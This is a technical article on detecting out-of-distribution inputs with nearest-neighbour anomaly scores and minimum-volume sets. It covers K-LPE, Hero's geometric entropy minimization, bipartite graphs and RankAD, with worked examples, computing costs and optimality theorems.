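# Nearest-neighbour anomaly scores and minimum-volume sets for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

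## Unfamiliar inputs and the minimum-volume set

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier returns a class from this list even for an out-of-distribution input. Statisticians have long studied closely related problems under the names anomaly, outlier and novelty detection.

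One family of methods measures how far a new input lies from its nearest training examples. Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, rank that distance against the same distance computed for each training example. The rank estimates which minimum-volume sets of the training distribution contain the input. A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that holds a given share of the distribution's probability.

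Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features it uses to separate the two vehicles happen to match some of the dog's features. Its training did not require it to learn what separates vehicles from animals. Its confidence does not reveal the problem either, because the network divides a total probability of 1 between "car" and "truck". A value of 0.99 for "truck" means only that truck is much more likely than car if the picture shows one or the other.

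Unfamiliar inputs also occur in medical imaging. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* describes the ISIC 2019 benchmark of skin-lesion photographs, which has 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories and 8,238 test images. About a quarter of the test images (2,047) belong to an "unknown" category that does not occur in training. A classifier that must assign every image to one of the eight training categories will misclassify all of them.

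*COMBOOD* (2026) formally defines the task for image classifiers as returning, along with the class label, a score that indicates whether the image is out of distribution. Its ideal detector is a function equal to 1 when the image comes from the training distribution and 0 otherwise. No function of a single input can do this in general, since the same input can often come from either source. A detector can still choose which inputs to accept and keep its errors small.

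It must also do this using only a sample from the nominal distribution, which produced the training inputs and has density f0, without any examples of anomalous inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the older fields partly by whether they assume this sample is clean. Novelty detection does, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. The theory below requires a clean sample, as in novelty detection.

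### Two errors, and a trap in how papers report them

Most detectors compute a single numerical score for each input and flag the input when its score crosses a threshold. A false alarm is a nominal input that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate α is the probability that the detector flags a nominal input. A miss is an out-of-distribution input that the detector does not flag. Power is the probability that the detector flags an out-of-distribution input, which is one minus the miss rate.

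The false-alarm rate depends only on the nominal distribution, so nominal data are enough to estimate it. Power depends on what the out-of-distribution inputs look like, so calculating it requires a sample of them or some assumption about them.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores as more anomalous than a random nominal one. A detector that scores inputs at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Because AUROC averages over every threshold, two detectors with the same AUROC may differ considerably in power at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate.

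Papers differ on which inputs count as "positive". In older work on anomaly detection, a positive is normally an anomaly. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows a convention common in papers on neural networks and counts in-distribution inputs as positives. It reports "FPR@TPR95", often shortened to FPR95, which is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. At that true positive rate, the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. A false positive is an out-of-distribution input that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

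The convention is not universal. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, labels in-distribution inputs 0 and out-of-distribution inputs 1 before computing the ROC curve. AUROC is the same under either coding if the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. FPR95 differs between the two codings, and a worked example below shows by how much.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

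Suppose the detector accepts every input inside some region and flags everything outside it. To keep the false-alarm rate at α or below, the region must hold at least 1 − α of the nominal probability. Many regions qualify. The whole input space does, though a detector that accepts the whole space never catches anything. The minimum-volume set is the qualifying region that takes up the least room. Hero, in *Geometric entropy minimization (GEM) for anomaly detection and localization*, writes it as the set Ω that solves

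minimise |Ω| subject to ∫_Ω f0(x) dx ≥ 1 − α,

where |Ω| is the volume of Ω: length in one dimension, area in two, and so on.

Clemencon and Thomas (2017) credit the concept of minimum-volume sets to Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and to Polonik in 1997, but special cases are older. In one dimension, the minimum-volume set among intervals is the shortest interval that holds the required share. Statisticians were using such intervals in the early 1970s to estimate the centre of a sample while limiting the influence of outliers.

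If out-of-distribution inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube, the chance of missing one equals the volume of the accepted region, so the smallest region misses the fewest. Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, give a weaker argument that doesn't assume an even spread. If the density of the out-of-distribution inputs never exceeds a constant C, the miss rate is at most C times the volume. This bound is of little use when those inputs are concentrated in a small part of the cube, because C is then large.

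The minimum-volume set is a density level set, the region where the density f0 is at least some value c. The histogram version illustrates this. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) divide the space into equal cells, count the training points in each, and add cells to the region, fullest first, until it holds the required share of the sample. Because all cells have the same volume, this order reaches the required share with the fewest cells and therefore the smallest volume.

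The general argument works the same way. Let L be the region where f0 is at least c, with c chosen so that L holds exactly 1 − α of the probability, and let A be any other region that holds at least that much. We can turn L into A by removing part of L and adding a part from outside it. The added part must hold at least as much probability as the removed part, because A holds at least as much as L. The density is at least c throughout the removed part and less than c throughout the added part. A given amount of probability takes up more volume at a lower density, so the added part is at least as large as the removed part, and A is at least as large as L.

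The one exception occurs when f0 has a plateau at exactly the height c. A region can then include any portion of the plateau that fills the quota, so several sets tie for the smallest volume. According to Scott and Nowak, every minimum-volume set contains the region where f0 is above c and lies within the region where f0 is at least c. When the plateau has zero volume, the minimum-volume set and these two regions coincide.

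A user could specify the density value c directly and skip the probability. Scott and Nowak advise against it for anomaly detection. The density is unknown, and its numerical value changes with the units of measurement, so no one has a natural way to pick c. The share 1 − α has a plain meaning and does not change when the unit of volume does. (They use the letter α for the share inside the set, where Hero and Zhao and Saligrama use it for the share outside.)

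Minimum-volume sets can have any shape, depending on the density. For a Gaussian distribution, they are ellipsoids. For a distribution with two clusters, they may consist of two separate regions. In that case, the detector flags an input midway between the clusters, while a rule based on distance from the mean would accept it because it is close to the overall mean.

### The p-value of an input

As α falls, the minimum-volume set grows, and each set contains all the smaller ones. An input η therefore has a place in the sequence, the point at which the expanding set first reaches it. The p-value of η is the nominal probability that still lies outside the set at that point. Since the sets are density level sets, the probability outside is the probability of all places no denser than η:

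p(η) = P0(x : f0(x) ≤ f0(η)),

where P0 denotes probability under the nominal distribution. Zhao and Saligrama define the p-value more generally. They suppose that anomalies have some density f1 and rank inputs by the ratio f1/f0. When f1 is uniform, a high ratio is the same thing as a low f0, and their definition reduces to the formula above.

For a one-dimensional bell curve, this is the two-sided p-value. A point two standard deviations above the mean has p = 0.046, the combined probability of both tails, because points are as sparse in the lower tail as in the upper.

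If f0 has no plateaus, the p-values of nominal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so exactly 5% of them are 0.05 or less. The rule "flag η when p(η) ≤ α" therefore has a false-alarm rate of α and accepts the minimum-volume set that contains a fraction 1 − α of nominal inputs. Zhao and Saligrama prove that, under their assumptions about the anomalies, this rule has the greatest power among rules with that false-alarm rate.

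A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of nominal inputs fall in places at least as sparse as the input being tested, not that this input has a 1% chance of being nominal. Even a detector that works perfectly at α = 0.05 flags one nominal input in twenty. Li and colleagues make a related point about vocabulary, that an anomaly, meaning an input from a low-density region of the training distribution, need not signal any shift in distribution.

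In the introduction to the founding paper, Zhao and Saligrama describe their scores as "empirical estimates of the volume of the MV sets containing the test point", and Root and colleagues repeat the wording. This can mislead, because both papers formally define the quantity being estimated as the p-value and prove that the score converges to it. The p-value is the nominal probability outside the set. A remote input lies on the boundary of a large minimum-volume set with little nominal probability outside it, so the volume is large and the p-value is small. If the density has no plateaus, each quantity determines the other, and ranking by volume reverses the ranking by p-value. The threshold α, however, applies only to the p-value.

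### A worked example: a Gaussian in the unit square

Hero gives a case in which everything has a closed form. The nominal distribution is a round two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.1 in each direction. Hero puts its mean at the origin, but the centre of the unit square is more convenient because the nearest edge is then five standard deviations away and practically all of the distribution fits inside.

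The density depends only on the distance r from the centre, so the minimum-volume sets are discs. The nominal probability outside a disc of radius r is exp(−r²/2σ²). Setting this equal to α gives the radius √(2σ² ln(1/α)) and the area 2πσ² ln(1/α). At α = 0.05 the radius is 0.245 and the area 0.188. The detector accepts inputs inside this disc and flags the rest.

If out-of-distribution inputs scatter uniformly over the square, 18.8% of them land in the disc and the detector misses them, so its power is 0.812. Hero's power formula instead assumes that a test input comes from the uniform distribution with probability ε and from the nominal one otherwise. The detector then flags an input with probability (1 − ε)α + ε(1 − |Ω|), which is 0.126 for ε = 0.1 and rises to 0.812 for ε = 1.

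Now take an input at a distance of 0.3 from the centre. Its p-value is exp(−0.09/0.02) = exp(−4.5) = 0.011, which is below 0.05, so the detector flags it. The disc that passes through it has an area of 0.283. Someone who took the score for a volume and compared 0.283 with 0.05 would accept this input. The values at other distances follow from the same formulas:

| Distance from centre | Density f0 | Area of the disc through the point | p-value | Decision at α = 0.05 |
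|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.65 | 0.031 | 0.607 | accept |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 0.126 | 0.135 | accept |
| 0.245 | 0.80 | 0.188 | 0.050 | boundary |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.283 | 0.011 | flag |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.0003 | flag |

The density at the boundary is 0.80. In Zhao and Saligrama's term "density level set at level α", α is a probability, not the density at the set's boundary.

In this example, the same detector's FPR95 more than doubles when anomalies rather than nominal inputs are treated as positives. With nominal inputs as positives, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is the area of the disc, 0.188. With anomalies as positives, it is the false-alarm rate at which the detector catches 95% of anomalies. The disc must then shrink to an area of 0.05, which leaves a fraction 0.451 of the nominal probability outside it, so FPR95 is 0.451. The AUROC is 0.937 under either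 convention.

An operator cannot work out from these figures alone how many alarms will be genuine, because that also depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are. If one input in a hundred is out of distribution, the detector at α = 0.05 raises about six alarms per hundred inputs, and only 14% of its alarms are correct. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve as a second summary when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

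Hero tested a nearest-neighbour detector on this problem, using five neighbours and 1,000 training points. The measured ROC curves were close to the theoretical ones. This is encouraging, but the test was in two dimensions and used the kind of anomaly that the theory assumes.

### Why the boundary is hard to find and one number is enough

The user usually has only a sample and doesn't know f0. One approach is to estimate the density and keep the region where the estimate exceeds a suitable threshold. Clemencon and Thomas call methods based on density estimation hardly feasible when the inputs have very many dimensions. Hero notes that the level set may be very difficult to determine in high dimensions even when f0 is known, since this still requires describing a surface in that space.

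The other approach is to estimate the set directly. Polonik (1997), in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, considers a class of candidate sets, such as ellipsoids or convex sets, and picks the smallest one that contains the required share of the sample. In his results, the error shrinks more slowly when the class is richer. In regular cases, if the true set and the candidates are ellipsoids, the error shrinks at nearly the rate n^(−1/3) for n training points, whatever the dimension. If the class consists of all convex sets in d dimensions, with d above 3, his rate is n^(−1/(d+1)). But a narrow class may not contain the true set, as when the candidates are ellipsoids and the distribution has two clusters.

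Polonik's results describe the limit of large samples. Scott and Nowak were, to their knowledge, the first to give explicit guarantees for finite samples. Their basic rule selects the smallest-volume candidate set whose share of the sample is at least the target minus a tolerance φ. With high probability, the chosen set's true nominal probability is no more than 2φ below the target, and its volume is no greater than that of the best candidate that meets the target. A second rule also chooses how fine the candidate sets should be, by minimising volume plus a penalty for complexity.

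The tolerance φ grows with the dimension d, because a histogram with k cells to a side has k^d cells. With ten cells to a side and 95% confidence, Scott and Nowak's formula gives a tolerance of 0.1 for about 3,650 training points in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions it takes about 350 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data may need less. Even the best possible rate depends on the dimension, however. For sets with reasonably smooth boundaries, Scott and Nowak give that rate as n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about a thousand times as much in ten. They reach this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, with sets built from decision trees. When only some of the input's coordinates affect the density, their method adapts and d counts only those. Their experiments are all in two dimensions, and they describe their algorithms as practical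 in low-dimensional settings.

A detector only needs to know which side of the boundary an input lies on, and the p-value is enough to determine this. Zhao and Saligrama build their method on this observation. Because the p-value is a proportion, it would be easy to estimate if inputs could be ranked correctly by density. The share of n nominal points with density no higher than that at η would estimate p(η) with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.007, regardless of the number of dimensions.

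Sorting the points remains difficult. Zhao and Saligrama's score, K-LPE, sorts them by the distance from each point to its K-th nearest neighbour, because neighbours are farther away where the density is low. They call this fundamentally different from estimating a density or a level set. They are right about the computation, because the method never represents a high-dimensional surface. The statistical difference is smaller, because the distance to a neighbour is itself a rough measure of local density and gets rougher as dimensions are added. The method doesn't need the density's actual value, though, because the score depends only on the order of the points. The same score also works for every false-alarm rate α, whereas a directly estimated set has to be re-estimated for each rate.

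## Computing the score from a nearest-neighbour graph

K-LPE, short for localized p-value estimation with K neighbours, starts from a reference set of n nominal points and ranks each new input against them. Zhao and Saligrama's procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a distance between points. Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the simplest choice.
2. For each reference point x_i, find R(x_i), the distance to its K-th closest neighbour among the other reference points.
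3. For a new input η, find R(η), the distance to its K-th closest reference point.
4. Compute the score, which is the share of reference points whose K-th neighbour distance is at least R(η).
5. Flag the input if the score is at most α.

In symbols, the score is

p̂(η) = (1/n) · #{i : R(x_i) ≥ R(η)},

where # counts the reference points that meet the condition. Joining every reference point to its K closest neighbours produces the K-nearest-neighbour graph, and R(x_i) is the length of the longest line from x_i to one of those neighbours. Step 2 depends only on the reference set, so the detector does it once and stores the n distances.

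An example that can be worked by hand has five reference points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, with K = 2.

| Reference point | Two closest neighbours | Distance to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 and 3 | 5 |

Three inputs then arrive, at 5, 7 and 12.

| Input | Two closest reference points | Distance to the second | Reference points with at least that distance | Score |
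|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 3 | 2 | 1, 4 and 8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 8 and 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 8 and 4 | 8 | none | 0 |

The detector flags only the input at 12 when α = 0.05, and also flags the one at 7 when α = 0.2. With five reference points, the score changes in steps of 0.2, so every α below 0.2 gives the same decisions.

The score depends on how ties are treated. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (Qian, Root and Saligrama, 2015) counts only reference points whose distance is strictly larger than the input's. Under this rule the input at 5 scores 0.2 instead of 0.6, because its distance ties with those of the points at 1 and 4. Ties are rare in continuous measurements but common in rounded or duplicated data.

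A reference point does not count as its own neighbour. An input at exactly 8 has a reference point at distance 0, so its second neighbour is the point at 4, which is a distance of 4 away. The reference point at 8 has a second-neighbour distance of 5, excluding itself. Inputs therefore look slightly more typical than the reference points they are ranked against, though the difference is small when n is large compared with K.

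Zhao and Saligrama demonstrate the procedure on 200 reference points from a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, with K = 6. They score 150 test points, half from the nominal distribution and half from a uniform one. The nominal points' scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, while the uniform points' scores cluster near 0. At α = 0.05, the flagged points lie mostly outside the true minimum-volume set.

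### Counting neighbours within a fixed radius

A variant called ε-LPE fixes a radius ε and counts neighbours. If N(x) is the number of reference points within distance ε of x, leaving out x itself, the score is the share of reference points that have no more neighbours than the input:

p̂(η) = (1/n) · #{i : N(x_i) ≤ N(η)}.

With ε = 2, the five reference points have 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 neighbours. The inputs at 5, 7 and 12 have 2, 1 and 0, which gives scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The inputs at 7 and 12 now tie. No input can score below 0.2, however remote it is, because a count can't fall below zero and the reference point at 8 already has no neighbours. Distances don't have this limit, since they keep growing as an input moves farther away.

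Widening the radius creates a different problem. With ε = 5, the input at 12 scores 0, but the input at 7 has four neighbours, as many as any reference point, so it scores 1. Zhao and Saligrama prefer K-LPE in practice because they find K easier to choose than ε.

### Why the distance follows the density

Consider a ball centred on a point x and just large enough to reach its K-th neighbour. It contains K of the n reference points, so it holds roughly K/n of the nominal probability. If the density hardly changes inside the ball, that probability is also about equal to the density at x times the ball's volume. Equating the two gives

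f0(x) ≈ K / (n · c_d · R(x)^d),

where d is the number of dimensions and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 on a line and π in the plane. Everything on the right except R(x) is the same for all points. Sorting points from the longest distance to the shortest therefore sorts them from the lowest estimated density to the highest, and the share of reference points with distances at least R(η) estimates the input's p-value.

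*Efficient anomaly detection using bipartite k-NN graphs* (Sricharan and Hero, 2011) uses the same estimate with K − 1 in place of K. For K = 2, this halves every density estimate. The order of the points, and so the score, stays the same.

For the Gaussian in the unit square from the worked example above, with 1,000 reference points and K = 5, the ball should hold 0.5% of the probability. At the centre, where the density is 15.9, this takes a radius of 0.010. At a distance of 0.3 from the centre, where the density is 0.18, the formula gives a radius of 0.095. The radius that actually holds 0.5% there is about 0.076, because part of the ball reaches into the denser region nearer the centre. The density estimate is therefore too high by a factor of about 1.5. In this example, the radius still ranks points correctly by density, since it grows steadily from the centre outwards.

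In Zhao and Saligrama's analysis, this blurring increases with the square of the ball's radius and with the curvature of the density. Smaller balls are more affected by chance, because the number of reference points in a region varies from sample to sample by a proportion of roughly 1/√K, or about 45% for K = 5 and 10% for K = 100. The choice of K has to balance these two errors.

### What K-LPE adds to the plain distance

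Outlier detection by K-th neighbour distance is older than K-LPE. In 2000, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, ranked the points of a data set by this distance and declared a chosen number of the top-ranked points outliers. Zhao and Saligrama cite this work as flagging a point when the distance crosses a threshold, whereas they write that their own detector uses "the global information available from the entire K-NN graph". Root and colleagues repeat the quoted sentence.

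The claim is wrong when it comes to ranking inputs. Once the detector has stored the reference distances, the score depends on the input only through R(η), and it never rises as R(η) grows. Flagging inputs with a score of at most α is therefore the same as flagging inputs whose distance exceeds the (m + 1)-th largest reference distance, where m is αn rounded down. In the hand example with α = 0.2, m is 1 and the second-largest reference distance is 2, so the detector flags any input whose distance is above 2. Sricharan and Hero also observe that K-LPE and the method of Ramaswamy and colleagues use only the distance to the K-th neighbour.

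The two detectors therefore have the same ROC curve and AUROC, apart from the effect of ties. Ties can only make the K-LPE score less informative than the raw distance. In the hand example, inputs at 12 and 100 have distances of 8 and 96, but both score 0, as does every input whose distance exceeds the largest reference distance. Keeping the raw distance alongside the score lets a reviewer start with the most extreme alarms.

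The stored distances do add a useful scale. A distance of 3 means nothing by itself because its interpretation depends on K, the units and the number of dimensions. A score of 0.2 means that a fifth of the reference points are at least as isolated as the input, so the user can read the threshold α as an approximate false-alarm rate. How close the actual rate comes to α in a finite sample is a matter of calibration. Ramaswamy and colleagues already had part of the idea of cutting by rank in 2000, since declaring 50 of 1,000 points outliers means flagging the most isolated 5%. But they were looking for outliers inside one data set, whereas K-LPE takes its cut-off from nominal data and applies it to new inputs.

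The score depends on more than the distance in one case, when the user knows the density f1 of the anomalies and it is not uniform. The general p-value then applies, and the estimate of its ratio f1/f0 is proportional to f1(x)·R(x)^d. An isolated input therefore counts as less suspicious if anomalies rarely occur in its part of the space. Zhao and Saligrama give formulas for this case in a footnote, but the K-LPE formula has two errors that anyone implementing it should correct. Its inequality is reversed, so with a constant f1 it counts the reference points with shorter distances, the opposite of the main formula. It also uses R where the density argument requires R^d. The footnote's formula for ε-LPE has the inequality in the right direction.

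### Hero's minimal graphs

Hero's geometric entropy minimization (GEM), from 2006, uses the whole graph. It pools the nominal points with the input and considers every subset that contains a fraction 1 − α of them. For each subset, it builds the nearest-neighbour graph and adds up the lengths of all the lines, each raised to a chosen power γ. The subset with the smallest total is the most tightly packed, and in large samples it identifies the minimum-volume set. The detector flags the input if this subset excludes it. Hero also gives a version that replaces the nearest-neighbour graph with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points.

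An exact search is infeasible. Hero illustrates the method with 200 training points and α = 0.1, and there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 180 points from 200. He points to greedy approximations, but his experiments use a much simpler special case, the leave-one-out graph, in which the subset omits a single point.

The leave-one-out detector deletes each of the n + 1 pooled points in turn and computes how much the graph's total length falls. It flags the input if deleting the input shortens the graph the most. Deleting a point removes the lines from it to its k nearest neighbours. Any other point that had the deleted point among its k nearest gets a line to its next-nearest neighbour instead.

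The input at 7 shows the difference from K-LPE. With k = 2 and plain distances as lengths, the two lines from each of the six points 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 add up to 19. Deleting 7 removes its lines of length 1 and 3, but the point at 8 then has a neighbour at distance 5 instead of one at distance 1, so the total is still 19. Deleting 1 or 8 instead would shorten the graph by 2, so the detector accepts the input at 7. For an input at 12, the total is 30, and deleting that input reduces it to 19. No other deletion shortens the graph by more than 3, so the detector flags the input.

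The leave-one-out detector can order inputs differently from the plain distance because its result depends on how the input affects its neighbours. Its weakness is that the user cannot choose the false-alarm rate separately from the sample size. If the input is nominal, each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be the most outlying, so the rate is about 1/(n + 1). Sricharan and Hero point out that a higher rate requires discarding data. A rate of 0.05 allows only 19 training points, so the detector cannot approach the ideal one as more data are collected.

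### Bipartite graphs and averaged distances

Sricharan and Hero remove this restriction by splitting the nominal data into a reference set of M points and a calibration set of N points. The detector searches only the reference set for the neighbours of calibration points and new inputs. The graph is bipartite, meaning every line runs from one set to the other. The score is the share of calibration points whose statistic is at least as large as the input's.

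Sricharan and Hero's statistic takes the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours and sums the s largest, each raised to the power γ. With s = 1, it ranks inputs by the k-th neighbour distance, and the method becomes K-LPE with separate calibration points. With s = k, it uses all k distances. They expect the sum to be less sensitive than a single distance to outliers in the training sample.

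The split also removes K-LPE's small asymmetry between inputs and reference points, because calibration points and inputs now have the same M candidate neighbours. However, it leaves fewer points for estimating the local density.

Sricharan and Hero compared the bipartite and leave-one-out detectors on the two-dimensional Gaussian from the worked example. They had 1,000 nominal points, of which the bipartite detector used 900 for reference and 100 for calibration, with k = 5 and s = 1. Its ROC curve came closer to the theoretical optimum. It was also far quicker on the 500 test points, taking 97 milliseconds for all of them together. The leave-one-out detector took about 60 milliseconds for each, which makes 30 seconds in total. (The printed total of 3,000 milliseconds is an arithmetical slip.)

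Averaging is another way to use more than one neighbour. Qian and Saligrama (2012), in *New statistic in P-value estimation for anomaly detection*, proposed a score of this kind, often written aK-LPE. In the simple form that Qian and colleagues use in 2015, the mean distance to the K nearest neighbours replaces the distance to the K-th:

G(x) = (1/K) · (D_1(x) + … + D_K(x)),

where D_j(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The rest of the procedure is the same as in K-LPE.

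Averaging can change the order of inputs. In the hand example, an input at 6 is 2 away from both 4 and 8. Its second-neighbour distance is therefore 2, the same as for the input at 5, and K-LPE gives both a score of 0.6. But the input at 5 has a closer first neighbour, so its mean distance is 1.5, compared with 2 for the input at 6. The reference points have mean distances of 1.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 4.5, so the averaged score is still 0.6 for the input at 5 but 0.2 for the input at 6.

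For their proofs, Qian and colleagues use a weighted average of the distances to neighbours ranked from about l/2 to 3l/2, for a chosen rank l. They multiply the distance to the i-th neighbour by (l/i)^(1/d). Where the density is roughly constant, the distance to the i-th neighbour is proportional to i^(1/d), so each weighted distance estimates the distance to the l-th neighbour, and averaging these estimates reduces the noise. In practice they drop the weights and take the plain mean of the distances to the nearest 20 neighbours. They report that this mean appears to work better than the distance to a single neighbour, although their main table of results doesn't include the single-neighbour score.

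They also stabilise the scores by resampling. They divide the training points at random into two halves, score each half using the other as the reference set, and average the results over 20 divisions.

### RankAD: learning to imitate the scores

All the detectors so far have to store nominal points and compute distances to them for every input. RankAD replaces this search with a learned function. *A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Qian, Root and colleagues, 2014) presents an early version. The method computes nearest-neighbour scores for the training points once, then trains a function g to rank those points in the same order as their scores.

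The learning method is a ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM), which is trained on pairs of items where one should rank above the other. The function g is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, each centred on a training point. The one centred on x' is exp(−‖x − x'‖²/σ²), where σ sets its width. The support vectors are the training points whose functions have non-zero weight.

Training begins by sorting the nominal points into m levels according to their scores. Every pair of points from different levels becomes a training pair, with the higher-scoring point, x_i, first and the lower-scoring one, x_j, second. The SVM then solves

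minimise ½‖g‖² + C Σ ξ_ij subject to g(x_i) − g(x_j) ≥ 1 − ξ_ij and ξ_ij ≥ 0 for every pair.

The constraint requires g to be larger at the higher-scoring point by at least 1. The slack ξ_ij measures how far a pair falls short of this, and C sets how heavily slack is penalised relative to ‖g‖², which is smaller for smoother functions. Qian and colleagues choose C and σ without anomalies by cross-validation, training g on part of the data and counting the pairs it puts in the wrong order on the rest.

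To score an input, RankAD computes g(η) and finds its place among the sorted values of g at the training points. The score should be the share of training points with g(x_i) ≤ g(η), since a small g indicates a sparse region. The 2015 paper and Root and colleagues' later version both print the algorithm with g(x_i) > g(η) instead, which would give anomalies scores near 1 and accept them. The error seems to come from mixing two conventions, since elsewhere the 2015 paper orders the pairs by neighbour distance, which makes a large g indicate an anomaly and the printed inequality correct.

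The 2015 algorithm imitates a score based on the averaged distance. Root and colleagues state their algorithm with the K-th neighbour distance, but use the averaged distance in their experiments.

Qian and colleagues use three levels throughout. They argue that more levels make g follow the nearest-neighbour ranking more closely, including its noise when the sample is small. Using three levels also reduces computation modestly. With 2,000 training points, three equal levels produce about 1.3 million pairs, compared with 2 million when every point has its own level. On a synthetic problem with K = 20, the AUROC stayed between 0.922 and 0.925 as the number of levels increased from three to ten, and the best possible value was 0.929.

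They argue that two levels are too few, and support this with an experiment on 1,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians. They first trained g on two levels divided at a p-value of 3%. The boundary for α = 0.03 was good, but the contours of g inside it were scaled copies of that boundary and did not match the density. Training with three equal levels gave contours that approximated the density level sets at several heights, so one trained function could be used for different false-alarm rates.

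The comparison changes both the number of levels and where they are divided, from 3% to one third and two thirds, so it doesn't show how two equal levels would have done. In the three-level design, points with p-values below one third all fall in the same level, so the training pairs don't include any comparisons between them. Yet typical thresholds such as 0.05 lie in this range. The order there comes from the smoothness of g and from the way its bumps fade with distance from the data. This worked in the two-dimensional example, and Qian and colleagues call the agreement surprising.

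### Computing costs

The table shows how the work grows with the number of nominal points n and the number of dimensions d, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Preparation | Each input |
|---|---|---|
| K-LPE, plain or averaged distance | n²d | nd |
| Leave-one-out graph | none required | n²d |
| Bipartite graph, M reference and N calibration points | NMd | Md |
| RankAD, s support vectors | n²(d + log n), plus SVM training | sd + log n |

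Most of K-LPE's preparation is computing the distance between every pair of the n reference points. For each input, it computes n more distances and compares the result with the n stored values. With 10,000 reference points in 512 dimensions, the preparation takes about 26 billion multiplications and each input takes about 5 million.

Some papers report a much higher running time for K-LPE. Sricharan and Hero put it at n²d per input, arguing that the detector has to build a new graph each time. The 2009 definition doesn't require a new graph, because each R(x_i) depends only on other reference points and so stays the same when an input arrives. Zhao and Saligrama give nd + n per input, assuming stored distances. Qian and colleagues include an n² term in their introduction but give nd in their section on running time.

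RankAD's scoring time per input depends on s, which cannot exceed n and which Qian and colleagues found to be much smaller on most data sets. They trained on 2,000 nominal points from each of eight data sets and timed the scoring of the test points. RankAD was faster than the averaged-distance score on all eight, by a factor of 3 on 36-dimensional satellite data and a factor of 59 on three-dimensional network traffic data. These times exclude training, which is the slow part. Their search covers 13 values of C and 21 of σ, so trying every combination means training the SVM for 273 settings, with four rounds of cross-validation for each. The extra training is worthwhile only when the detector has many inputs to score or must answer quickly.

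## What the optimality and consistency theorems establish

Zhao and Saligrama support K-LPE with two theorems. The optimality theorem states that flagging inputs whose exact p-value is at most α gives the greatest possible power at that false-alarm rate. The consistency theorem states that the K-LPE score converges to the exact p-value as the sample grows. A detector can therefore miss an anomaly either because the anomaly's exact p-value is above α, which more data cannot change, or because the sample is too small for the score to be accurate.

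### Why thresholding the p-value is optimal

Suppose that test inputs have the density

f = (1 − π)f0 + πf1,

where f1 is the density of the anomalies and π is their share. For a single value of π, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule. The detector should flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio f/f0, with the cut-off set so that a nominal input exceeds it with probability α. In this case the ratio is

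f(η)/f0(η) = (1 − π) + π · f1(η)/f0(η).

This ratio rises with f1/f0 for every π above 0. Changing π changes its values but not the order of the inputs, so the same region is best for every π. Statisticians call such a rule uniformly most powerful.

The lemma follows from an exchange argument like the one for minimum-volume sets. Let A be the region where f1/f0 is at least t, with t chosen so that A holds exactly α of the nominal probability, and let B be any other region that holds at most α. The part of A outside B holds at least as much nominal probability as the part of B outside A. The anomaly density is at least t times the nominal density inside A and less than t times the nominal density outside it. A therefore catches at least as many anomalies as B.

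The general p-value expresses this rule on a fixed scale:

p(η) = P0(x : f1(x)/f0(x) ≥ f1(η)/f0(η)).

The p-value of η is the nominal probability of all points where the ratio f1/f0 is at least as high as it is at η. If the ratio has no plateaus, exactly a fraction α of nominal inputs have p-values of α or less, and these are the inputs with the highest ratios. Zhao and Saligrama's proof uses the distribution of the p-value, which is uniform for nominal inputs. For the mixture, the density of the p-value at u is (1 − π) plus π times the ratio where the p-value equals u. This density decreases steadily between 0 and 1 because the ratio falls as u rises.

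When f1 is uniform, the rule flags everything outside the minimum-volume set Ω, a result Hero states without proof. If f0 is also uniform over the unit cube, every region that holds 1 − α of the probability has volume 1 − α. Hero's power formula, used earlier in the worked example, then gives a power of α whatever the share of anomalies, so the detector flags anomalies no more often than nominal inputs.

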